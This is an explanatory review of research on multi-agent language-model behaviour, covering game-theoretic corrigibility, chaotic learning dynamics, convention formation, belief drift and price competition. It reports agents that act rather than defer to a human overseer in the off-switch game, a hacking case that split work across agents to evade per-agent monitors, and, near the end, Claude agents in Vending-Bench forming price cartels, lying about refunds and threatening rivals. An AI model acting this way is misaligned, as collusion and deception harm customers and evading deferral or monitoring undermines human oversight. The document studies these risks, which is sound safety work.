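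| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 cancels | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cancels, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But in the only equilibrium where neither agent randomizes, both launch. If agent 1 waits while agent 2 launches, the human might run only campaign 2, and agent 1 expects that to lose money. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching, and agent 2 has the same incentive.

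The proof turns the two-agent problem back into the single-agent one. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the value of both actions together. Once agent 2 acts, agent 1 can affect only what its own action adds:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

Agent 1 therefore faces the original off-switch game with z in place of u, and the same limit applies. If the combined value is the sum of the two separate values, z equals u₁, so individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group of any size. Otherwise, z can exceed the limit even when u₁ does not. In the advertising example, z has a mean of 0.38 for agent 1. Splitting the budget also makes agent 1 less uncertain about what its campaign adds, which lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.16, below that mean.

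Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because adding a constant of just 0.15 to the joint value makes an agent with a mean of 0.4 stop waiting. But that agent was already close to the limit, and the same constant would not affect an agent with a mean of 0.1. Splitting the budget has a larger effect. By their formula, launching both campaigns is an equilibrium when each agent expects 0.31 from its own campaign and −0.31 from the other's, which is well inside the limit for an agent alone.

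The theorem proves that such groups exist but does not show how common they are. The definition is also strict, since one bad equilibrium is enough to disqualify a group. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two nations' cyber-defence agents, which have one equilibrium where both wait and receive 6 each, and another where both act and receive 3 each. Agents that could communicate might well settle on the better one. In the main model, the failure also depends on human error, because waiting for a faultless overseer is never worse than acting, whatever the other agent does. In the advertising example, neither agent revises its estimate, even though each knows that the other disagrees about both campaigns.

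Developers may be able to design systems that avoid the problem. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewards that make the agents' contributions roughly additive, or explicit incentives to wait. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied what an agent must believe to keep deferring to a human in some two-player games, in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*.

Other safety properties may also fail to carry over from individual agents to a group. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents, so a monitor that checked each agent separately had little to flag. People designed this division of labour, so the case shows that harmless parts can add up to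 harm, but not that agents will divide work this way on their own.

### Chaos in small games

The agents in the off-switch game choose once. Agents that play repeatedly and learn from the results can be hard to predict even if an observer knows the rules, the payoffs and exactly how each agent learns.

Take two players of rock-paper-scissors who each keep a probability for every move. In a learning rule called replicator dynamics, the probability xᵢ of move i changes at the rate

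dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − the player's average payoff)

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a loss −1, and one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, paper earns 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25. An opponent that had been mixing the moves equally shifts towards paper, which leads the first player to shift towards scissors, and so on. In the ordinary game, the two players' probabilities circle around one third forever.

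Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that some paths in this game become chaotic when ties are broken slightly in favour of one player, as *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) adds that chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind an arbitrary starting point will produce. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, found that under replicator dynamics the ordinary game is never chaotic with two players but can be with three in a ring.

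A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow exponentially. If an error doubles every ten rounds, an error of one in a million grows to one in a thousand after 100 rounds and makes the forecast useless after about 200. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 rounds.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) tested whether such games are exceptional by generating random two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. The simulated players scored every move by how well it would have done so far, gradually discounted old rounds, and chose high-scoring moves more often. Play usually settled down when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly equal to the other's loss. When the players had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, play usually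 kept changing, often chaotically. In the most complex case shown, a move whose probability had fallen as low as 10^−72 could later dominate play in a sudden burst.

Galla and Farmer also compared their settings with those that fit people's behaviour in experiments, and concluded that real decision-making may be in or near the chaotic range. But most of those experiments used games with far fewer moves. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the same model to more than two players.

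### Games that can imitate a computer

*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that for almost any system that changes smoothly over time, there is a table of payoffs that makes replicator dynamics imitate that system as closely and for as long as desired.

The proof approximates the system's equations with polynomials, then rewrites these as a model of species whose populations affect one another's growth. Some of the effects involve several species at once, so the proof adds extra species to stand for these combinations, until every effect is between a pair. A known conversion then turns this population model into a game, with the species as moves. For the Lorenz system, the three-variable model behind the phrase "butterfly effect", the method gives a game with 11 moves.

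In the Lorenz game, players can perform well while their behaviour stays chaotic. Regret is the difference between a player's average payoff and what the best single move would have earned in hindsight. It falls to zero in this game, so a developer who checked only average performance would see nothing unusual.

The same three researchers proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) that there is a game in which replicator dynamics can carry out any computer program. The players' probabilities enter a particular region if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. So no procedure can determine, for every starting point of this game, whether play will ever reach a given region. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

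Chaos and undecidability limit prediction in different ways. Chaos limits it because the starting point can't be measured exactly, and a more precise measurement lets a forecaster predict somewhat further ahead. Undecidability remains even if the forecaster knows the starting point exactly, but it applies only to questions with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Some long-run questions about chaotic systems are easy to answer. For example, every path of the Lorenz system eventually enters a certain bounded region and stays there.

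A time limit also makes safety easier to verify. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate corrigibility. However, a computer can efficiently certify safety over a fixed number of steps.

### What the learning results imply for language models

Worst-case theorems do not show that typical systems are unpredictable. Andrade and colleagues note that specific games may be decidable. Their proof shows that an undecidable game exists with at most about 10^17 moves. They expect the true minimum to be much smaller, but nobody has shown that a small game can be undecidable. The proof also assumes that players adjust continuously, whereas language-model agents act in turns. It is an open question whether the result holds for the step-by-step version of the learning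 rule.

This reply is weaker against Galla and Farmer, who found chaos across a wide range of random games. But the games that agents play in practice, such as markets and job queues, have structured payoffs rather than random ones, which could make behaviour either more or less stable.

A more serious problem is that language models do not learn by these rules. They adapt to one another only through their context. Even small changes to a learning rule can matter. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that letting players make occasional mistakes can lead to chaos in some cases and suppress it in others. Itkin found that only the last few interactions affected a DeepSeek model. This might suggest stability, since short memories led to stability in Galla and Farmer's games, but it is only an analogy.

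Simulated societies with the same starting conditions can reach different outcomes because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so these differences don't prove that the system is chaotic. A better test would be to fix the random choices, change one detail of the starting conditions, and measure how quickly the two runs diverge.

When chaos makes individual paths unpredictable, researchers may still be able to forecast their overall pattern. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* fitted a model to data from the altered rock-paper-scissors game, and the model's pattern of orbits was almost indistinguishable from the real one. Galla and Farmer could likewise use a game's payoffs and the players' memory to estimate whether play would settle. A developer could use such a forecast to learn that a market of agents will be volatile,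 but not to predict the day of a crash.

### Training and company together

The third argument comes from a long dispute in psychology over whether character or circumstances better explain what people do. Interactionists hold that the two work together. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to language-model agents.

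Language-model agents differ from the agents in older research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which usually start as blank slates. If blank-slate agents learn to copy a skilled neighbour, the explanation must lie in their learning algorithm, rewards and surroundings. Those three factors cannot fully explain what a language model does in a group, because it already has extensive knowledge of human social behaviour before it meets another agent.

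Ferrarotti and colleagues describe the process with a simple formal model. At each step, agent i receives an observation eᵢ of its environment and information dᵢ from the other agents, and its new internal state is

hᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, dᵢ)

Pretraining helps determine the function fᵢ, while the social context enters through the information dᵢ, which depends on the previous states of all the agents. Suppose two models each defect in 10% of social dilemmas when their partners cooperate, but in a group with a few defectors, one still defects 10% of the time and the other defects 60% of the time. They would score the same on a test with cooperative partners, and a group study that used only one of them would be misleading about the other.

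This argument for a research programme proves less than the theorems do. Almost any experimental result would be compatible with the claim that both training and context matter. The claim becomes more informative when researchers measure how much each contributes, as De Marzo and his co-authors did with separate numbers for a model's bias (h) and its majority force (β).

Those experiments and Baumann and Starnini's cascades are also the best evidence against the strong version of the argument, which holds that neither factor can be studied alone. Their success in predicting group behavior from single agents supports a weaker version, that researchers can test a single agent as long as they vary its context across the situations it will meet.

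Ferrarotti and colleagues recommend using causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to separate the two influences in richer settings. Ordinary experiments rely on the assumption that treating one subject does not affect the others. This fails in a group of agents because a new instruction to one of them can change what all the rest do. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning whole groups to each condition, but then a run with 30 agents counts as one observation instead of 30.

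## Experiments on how agents reach agreement and influence one another

One way to test how interaction affects agents, beyond the effects of their training, is to give a group a choice between equally good options and see what it settles on. An arbitrary choice that people share because others make it, such as driving on the left, is called a convention. Researchers often study how conventions form by using the naming game, in which pairs of players try to say the same word.

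### One round of the naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play this game. Their standard group has 24 agents, all running the same model.

Suppose the program randomly pairs agents A and B. Each receives a prompt that describes a two-player game, lists ten letters in random order and asks which letter "Player 1" should pick. Both agents gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. For each of the agent's last five interactions, the prompt also lists its own letter, its partner's letter and the points. A picks Q and B picks M, so both lose points. The program adds the result to both memories and draws another random pair.

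The groups reached agreement even though the prompt doesn't mention a group and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one letter had taken over by population round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Fifteen rounds is about 30 interactions per agent if a population round has as many interactions as there are agents, as in the researchers' later papers. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

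In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent with one past interaction kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If every agent always did this, mismatched partners would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depends on exceptions to this pattern, which become more common once an agent remembers several conflicting results.

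### A bias that appears only in groups

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and his co-authors compared the groups' choices with the letter a single agent chose first, when its memory was empty.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
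| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, yet groups of either Llama 3 model always settled on M. Claude's 26 to 14 split is weaker evidence, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

The bias comes from how the models respond to what they remember. A Llama 3.1 agent that first played Q against M and then M against Q picks M next 55% of the time. An agent with the letters reversed, which played M against Q and then Q against M, picks M 85% of the time, whereas it would do so 45% of the time if the model treated the two letters alike. Because of such differences, M makes up 56% of third choices. Each additional M then makes other agents more likely to meet M and remember it.

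Single agents are therefore unbiased only when their memory is empty. As with Baumann and Starnini's cascades, the group bias is emergent even though researchers can predict it from a single agent, in this case by giving that agent the right memories.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used this fact to study much larger groups. With two words to choose from, each remembered interaction has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five interactions has only 1,365 possible memories. The researchers measured how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 were to choose each word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models.

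The experiments used 11 pairs of words from a test of stereotypes. Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes developed one where single agents had none, and sometimes reversed one. For example, a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but groups of QwQ or Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups running the other two models settled on "his".

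The favoured word won more often as groups grew. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that "African" won rose with group size from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a larger one, so the slight bias in the agents' responses decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

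In some cases the losing word would also have been stable if a group had started with it, but large groups that start with empty memories never settle on it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that whether a shared word counts as a norm can depend on the size of the group. A convention is supposed to be arbitrary, and it is hard to call a choice arbitrary if a group of 10,000 agents makes the same one every time.

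Unlike in these results, larger groups often failed to agree in the experiments by De Marzo and his co-authors. This may be because their prompt listed every agent, so it grew with the group, whereas an agent in the naming game never sees more than its last five interactions. Even so, large Llama groups failed to settle on "old" or "young", and on "less" or "more".

### How many holdouts it takes to overturn a convention

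Once a group has a convention, researchers can test its stability by adding a committed minority of agents that always use a competing word. Theoretical models suggest that such a minority can convert everyone else once it reaches a threshold of between 10% and 40% of the group. In an experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found a much wider range. M is the favoured letter here, so overturning it should be harder.

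| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The highest figure, 16 agents out of 24, is a majority. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs, with a memory of three interactions instead of five, so the comparison between models is rough.

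In these tests any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed 10,000 agents on networks and simulated their choices using the response probabilities from the earlier study. On the most uneven network, where a few hubs had far more contacts than other agents, the median committed minority needed to overturn the convention was 16% if its members were placed at random, 3% if they occupied the hubs, and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions. Hubs take part in more interactions, so a committed agent in a hub contradicts the convention more often.

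For most of the models, randomly placed minorities could overturn a convention more easily on a network than in a fully mixed group. The exception was Llama's favoured words, which took a median of 24% of agents to overturn in a mixed group and 31% on a network where every agent had four contacts.

The structure of the network sometimes changed which convention a group chose. GPT-4o groups of 100,000 always chose "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but always chose "he" when each agent had four fixed contacts. Fixed contacts also allowed Llama groups to settle on either "old" or "young", which they had otherwise failed to do. The groups failed again when the researchers kept the number of contacts the same but reshuffled them before every interaction. Agents with lasting contacts can apparently build local agreements that then spread.

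### Coordination or recall

Models may have read about the naming game during training, and so may only be reproducing its known outcome. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed 14 models the rules from the original experiment and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that play would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also said that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last word that matched, which would make repetition trivial.

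In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models were describing a game with one fixed partner. When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. Advice for that game doesn't produce a convention across 24 agents, because pairs that stuck to their first successful word would leave the group divided. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why groups give in to a committed minority, or why different models favour different words.

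The reply is convincing about group bias and tipping points, because a model could not have learned from the published literature that M should beat Q. It is less convincing about the basic finding that groups agree, because models may well have learned from human writing to adapt to a partner, and that general habit would be enough to start a group toward agreement.

A control in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) shows that a shared habit can easily look like negotiation. Bin Tareaf tested 12 small open-weight models in groups of 24 agents, giving every agent the same list of ten names in the same order. Ten of the models formed conventions, six of them at 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. He had detailed records for five of those six, and in all five the agents matched in every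 one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list.

When each agent received its own shuffled list, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still all settled on the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its position. Flint Ashery and his co-authors had shuffled their lists from the start, so position can't explain their results. Their groups still always settled on "A" when choosing from the whole alphabet, but single agents already preferred "A", so the groups didn't need to negotiate to agree on it.

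Bin Tareaf's results also depended on details that should not matter. Agents running Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described their persona, and in none when a table gave the same information. Agents running Llama 3.1 8B never formed one until he gave them a self-interested persona, after which they always did. For seven models, he could estimate how large a committed minority had to be to succeed, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21% to 25%.

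Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can have opposite effects on different models. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. At high temperature, groups running Llama 3.1 8B agreed more slowly, because agents too often dropped the words they knew for a new one, while groups running Phi-3 14B agreed faster. At the lowest temperature, the Phi-3 agents often failed to recognise a word they already had, and their groups still used about seven different words after 90,000 steps. The prompt may have contributed to these errors, because the question was worded as whether to add a word to the agent's list, but after a "yes" the program deleted every other word.

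### Influence without a reward for agreement

The naming game pays agents to match, so it can't show whether they would influence one another anyway. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this with eight models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each agent gave a probability that some factual claim was true, saw another agent's estimate and then revised its own. Over 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar measured how far the agent moved towards its peer:

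λ = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate)

Suppose an agent starts at 0.4 and its peer is at 0.8. If the agent moves to 0.6, λ is 0.5 and it has moved halfway to its peer. If it moves to 0.9, λ is 1.25 and it has become more confident than either of them was. If it drops to 0.3, λ is −0.25 and it has moved away from its peer.

Standard theories of consensus assume that people average their opinions, which keeps λ between 0 and 1. For the models, λ often fell outside this range, in both directions. Their average estimate also tended to drift with each exchange. If the average starts at m and each exchange raises it by b, then after T exchanges it is m + Tb, up to a maximum of 1. A group that starts at 0.3 and gains 0.01 per exchange reaches 1, or certainty, after 70 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true.

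Dhayalkar fitted rules to these measurements and simulated 10,000 agents. Groups based on four of the eight models ended up confident in false claims on every network tested. Differences in network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in outcomes. Passaro and his co-authors found that networks matter a good deal, but they mostly measured how fast groups agree and how easily a minority can change the group's mind. If every agent drifts in the same direction, the network has little effect on where they end up. The eight models were small, though, and larger ones might be less likely to drift from the facts.

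### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known case of drift involves two agents. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, described open-ended conversations between two copies of the model. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who ran them recalls that nearly all followed the same path, turning almost at once to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, and finally to something like "spiritual bliss". Anthropic called this an attractor state, meaning one that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

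According to a passage from Anthropic reproduced in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, models also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave them specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Anthropic wrote that it had not intentionally trained for such behaviour.

In a later test, several Claude models each talked with a copy of themselves in 200 conversations of 30 turns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* lists the most common main topic for each model. Consciousness came first for both Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its own behaviour was a performance (46%), and Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself (50%). The Opus 4 figure need not contradict the earlier account, since a conversation can turn to consciousness at some point and still be mainly about something else.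 The opening instructions also varied.

Other companies' models may behave similarly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) reports that copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, like copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved into spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. However, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign each conversation to one of six phases from earlier work on the bliss state. A judge limited to those six options may find the bliss state more often than one that describes conversations freely. A separate analysis of the text found that each model's conversations tended to end in a region typical of that model, with some overlap between models.

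There are at least three explanations for the pattern, and they could all be partly right:

- **Accumulated drift.** Each copy responds warmly to the other and goes slightly further, and no person changes the subject. Dhayalkar's arithmetic describes how small steps could add up in this way, although he measured beliefs about facts and not topics of conversation.
- **Self-reference.** A model told to talk freely to a copy of itself has little to discuss except itself. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that a single model makes similar claims about consciousness when researchers prompt it to keep attending to its own state. A second agent is therefore not necessary for the claims, though it may be for the gratitude.
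- **Training.** Developers give each model a particular character, which could explain why different versions of Claude end up on different topics.

A useful test would compare a model talking to a copy of itself, to a different model, and to itself in one continuous monologue, each over the same number of turns. If the monologue ended the same way as the conversations, interaction would have added little. None of these conversations is good evidence that the models are conscious. In the study of single models, internal features associated with deception and role-play affected whether Llama 70B claimed to be conscious.

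### Fear in a simulated crowd

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) studies emotional influence among agents that move around a virtual space. About every three seconds, each agent's model receives a description of the expressions, movements and sounds of nearby agents, along with its own agent's personality, mood and recent memories. The model returns a new mood and an outward expression that other agents may notice. The program then moves the agent's mood halfway to the new value, so an agent with a pleasantness score of 0.2 ends up at −0.2 if its model returns −0.6.

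Earlier crowd simulations used formulas to pass emotion from one agent to the next. This one does not, so fear can spread only if the models respond fearfully to what they perceive. In small, sparse crowds, alarm spread outward from the first frightened agents, and the alarmed share of the crowd levelled off above zero. The mix of personalities affected whether an ambiguous event caused panic and whether agents reacted to a provocation with anger or fear.

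Some of this pattern comes from the design. Agents can see others only within 8 metres and hear screams only within 20, so alarm was almost bound to spread as a moving front. The personalities also give the models a strong hint, since a model can infer from its training how a highly neurotic character ought to react to people screaming. The results differed among the four models tested, and Durupinar has not yet compared the simulated panics with real ones.

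### The spread of misaligned ideas

Safety researchers worry more about agents passing on harmful goals than about simulated fear. Anderson reviews two studies from 2026. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. Weckbecker and colleagues studied spread through subliminal associations, which influence a model without being apparent in a message's content. Anderson expects these to be much harder to filter or monitor because the messages would contain no visibly harmful content to detect.

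Anderson points out an important limitation of this reassuring result. Researchers have to choose which ideas to release into a test group, and those may be less contagious than the ideas that would arise and survive among real agents. Even if a test group easily contains the chosen ideas, real agents may not contain the more contagious ones.

Many agents can also misbehave at the same time without any contagion. Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from the effect of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. If a hundred agents read the same file and something in it triggers bad behaviour, the result may look like contagion even if the agents never exchanged a message. Researchers can separate the two by testing agents in isolation, since an agent that misbehaves after reading the file on its own did not pick up the behaviour from other agents.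 Filtering messages between agents would not prevent misbehaviour triggered by a shared file.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

Each of these experiments tests for a particular kind of influence. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a more general test based on information theory. The test measures how well the agents' current behaviour predicts what happens next, and how much of that prediction requires looking at several agents together.

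Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 as if by tossing a coin, and the group succeeds in the next round only if their choices differ. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both predicts it perfectly. The two choices together therefore provide one bit of information about the outcome that neither provides alone, which information theorists call synergy. If both agents had instead copied the same signal, either choice would be enough to predict the outcome, and the information would be redundant.

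Riedl applied the test to groups of agents playing a guessing game. The agents could not exchange messages and received only minimal feedback on the group's result. Groups with no special instructions showed synergy over time but little sign of working towards a common goal. Giving each agent a persona made their roles more distinct and stable. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another. Baselines without coordination did not reproduce these results.

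The control groups show that a high synergy score is not enough to establish teamwork, because agents that react to the same feedback can become statistically linked without helping one another. The measure can also miss successful coordination. When all 24 agents in a naming game say M every time, their answers don't vary, so there is no information to divide up and the synergy is zero. The measure is better suited to groups whose members need to act differently than to groups whose members need to act alike.

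### Mixed groups and choices with consequences

Nearly all the groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. Real environments will often mix models, and the naming-game results don't offer a simple way to predict the outcome. QwQ groups settle on "her" and GPT-4o groups on "his", so a group with 12 agents of each kind might follow the model with the stronger bias, split, or reach a result that depends on which agents happened to meet first. Simulating this with the stored probabilities would take little compute. A model that resists change could also act much like a committed minority without being instructed to.

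An agent in the naming game loses nothing by switching from Q to M, but an agent that gives up a file format or a safety rule may fail at its task. Bin Tareaf's groups could form conventions but did not behave like people when their interests conflicted, so success in the naming game may reveal little about how agents handle such conflicts.

The naming game is also hard mainly because agents can't discuss which name to use. If they shared a message board, one agent could write "let's all use M" and the group might agree in a single round. But a single persuasive message would then have the influence that a committed minority has to build up through repeated encounters.

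## Experiments on competition, prices and shared resources

Unlike players of the naming game, who can gain only by matching each other, sellers in a market have reasons both to match each other's high prices and to undercut them. Customers are worse off if sellers match high prices.

Suppose three sellers each buy a product for 10, and 90 customers will pay up to 20 for it and buy from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 20, each sells to 30 customers and earns 300 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 90 customers and earns 810 that round. But if its rivals respond by selling at cost from then on, it makes no profit in later rounds.

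Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much later rounds matter to the seller. Let δ be the value of the next round's profit relative to this round's. It may be below 1 because the seller is impatient or because the game might end. Charging 20 forever is worth

300 + 300δ + 300δ² + … = 300/(1 − δ)

This is at least 810 when δ is about 0.63 or higher. With eight sellers, each earns only 112.5 per round from sharing the market, so δ has to be at least 0.86. High prices are therefore harder to sustain in larger groups.

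Sellers that don't trust each other to keep prices high will undercut one another until the price is barely above 10. They then charge identical prices, as colluding sellers might, so matching prices alone can't show whether sellers are colluding or competing.

### Price-fixing with and without messages

Before anyone ran such experiments with language models, economists found that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not exchange messages, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error they charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, a punishment nobody had programmed, and then both gradually returned to the high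 price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in 2024 that sellers running GPT-4 reached high prices within only a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the instructions affected prices, which were lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

In Anthropic's pricing game, every agent paid a wholesale price of 10. The agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on price floors, and those without one still matched prices to the penny. In the first round, one agent with a channel also offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would divide the market so that the sellers did not have to compete.

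The evidence of collusion is much stronger for the agents that could talk, because they stated what they were doing. Anthropic also describes the silent agents as colluding, but did not publish the price they matched at. A shared price of 20 would support that description, while 10.01 would suggest competition. Anthropic also did not publish the number of runs, so it is unclear how reliably either result repeats.

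These pricing games usually simulate customers with formulas, but agents may soon buy on people's behalf as well as sell. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. Every model tested used the chat channel to negotiate and enforce price floors. The auctions included no simple scripted traders for comparison, so they are better evidence that models will agree to fix prices than of how much those agreements raised prices.

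### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, gives agents a much longer task. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

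According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about having paid refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces some of this to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8.

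Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less than earlier models did, and found no deception or power-seeking. Anderson's claim that the cartels and other bad behaviour then disappeared goes further than this evidence. In one run, an Opus 4.8 agent considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, agreed to collude anyway and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8 also frequently threatened price wars, warning in one case that a competitor "would bleed out first". The threat of a price war also keeps prices at 20 in the example with three sellers.

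The relevant passage of the system card concerns the single-player version, which has no competing seller to form a cartel with. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may also differ in other ways that affect how they do business. To measure how the training affects price-fixing, Anthropic would need to compare, in the Arena, two models that differ only in whether they had the training.

Removing the training may also have made the model worse at business. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished the single-player game with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. Anthropic attributes the decline to a weaker ability to spot scams and negotiate. Opus 4.8 did better at the lower "High" reasoning setting, finishing with $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that longer reasoning filled the agent's context and forced it to condense its memory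 more often.

Price-fixing increased again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

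Although it colluded, Fable 5 finished the Arena games behind both competitors. One possible reason is that a cartel that leaves out one seller can be worse for its members than no cartel. In the earlier example, two sellers that hold their price at 20 earn nothing if the third charges 19. But Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7 when it played alone, so it may simply have been worse at running a shop.

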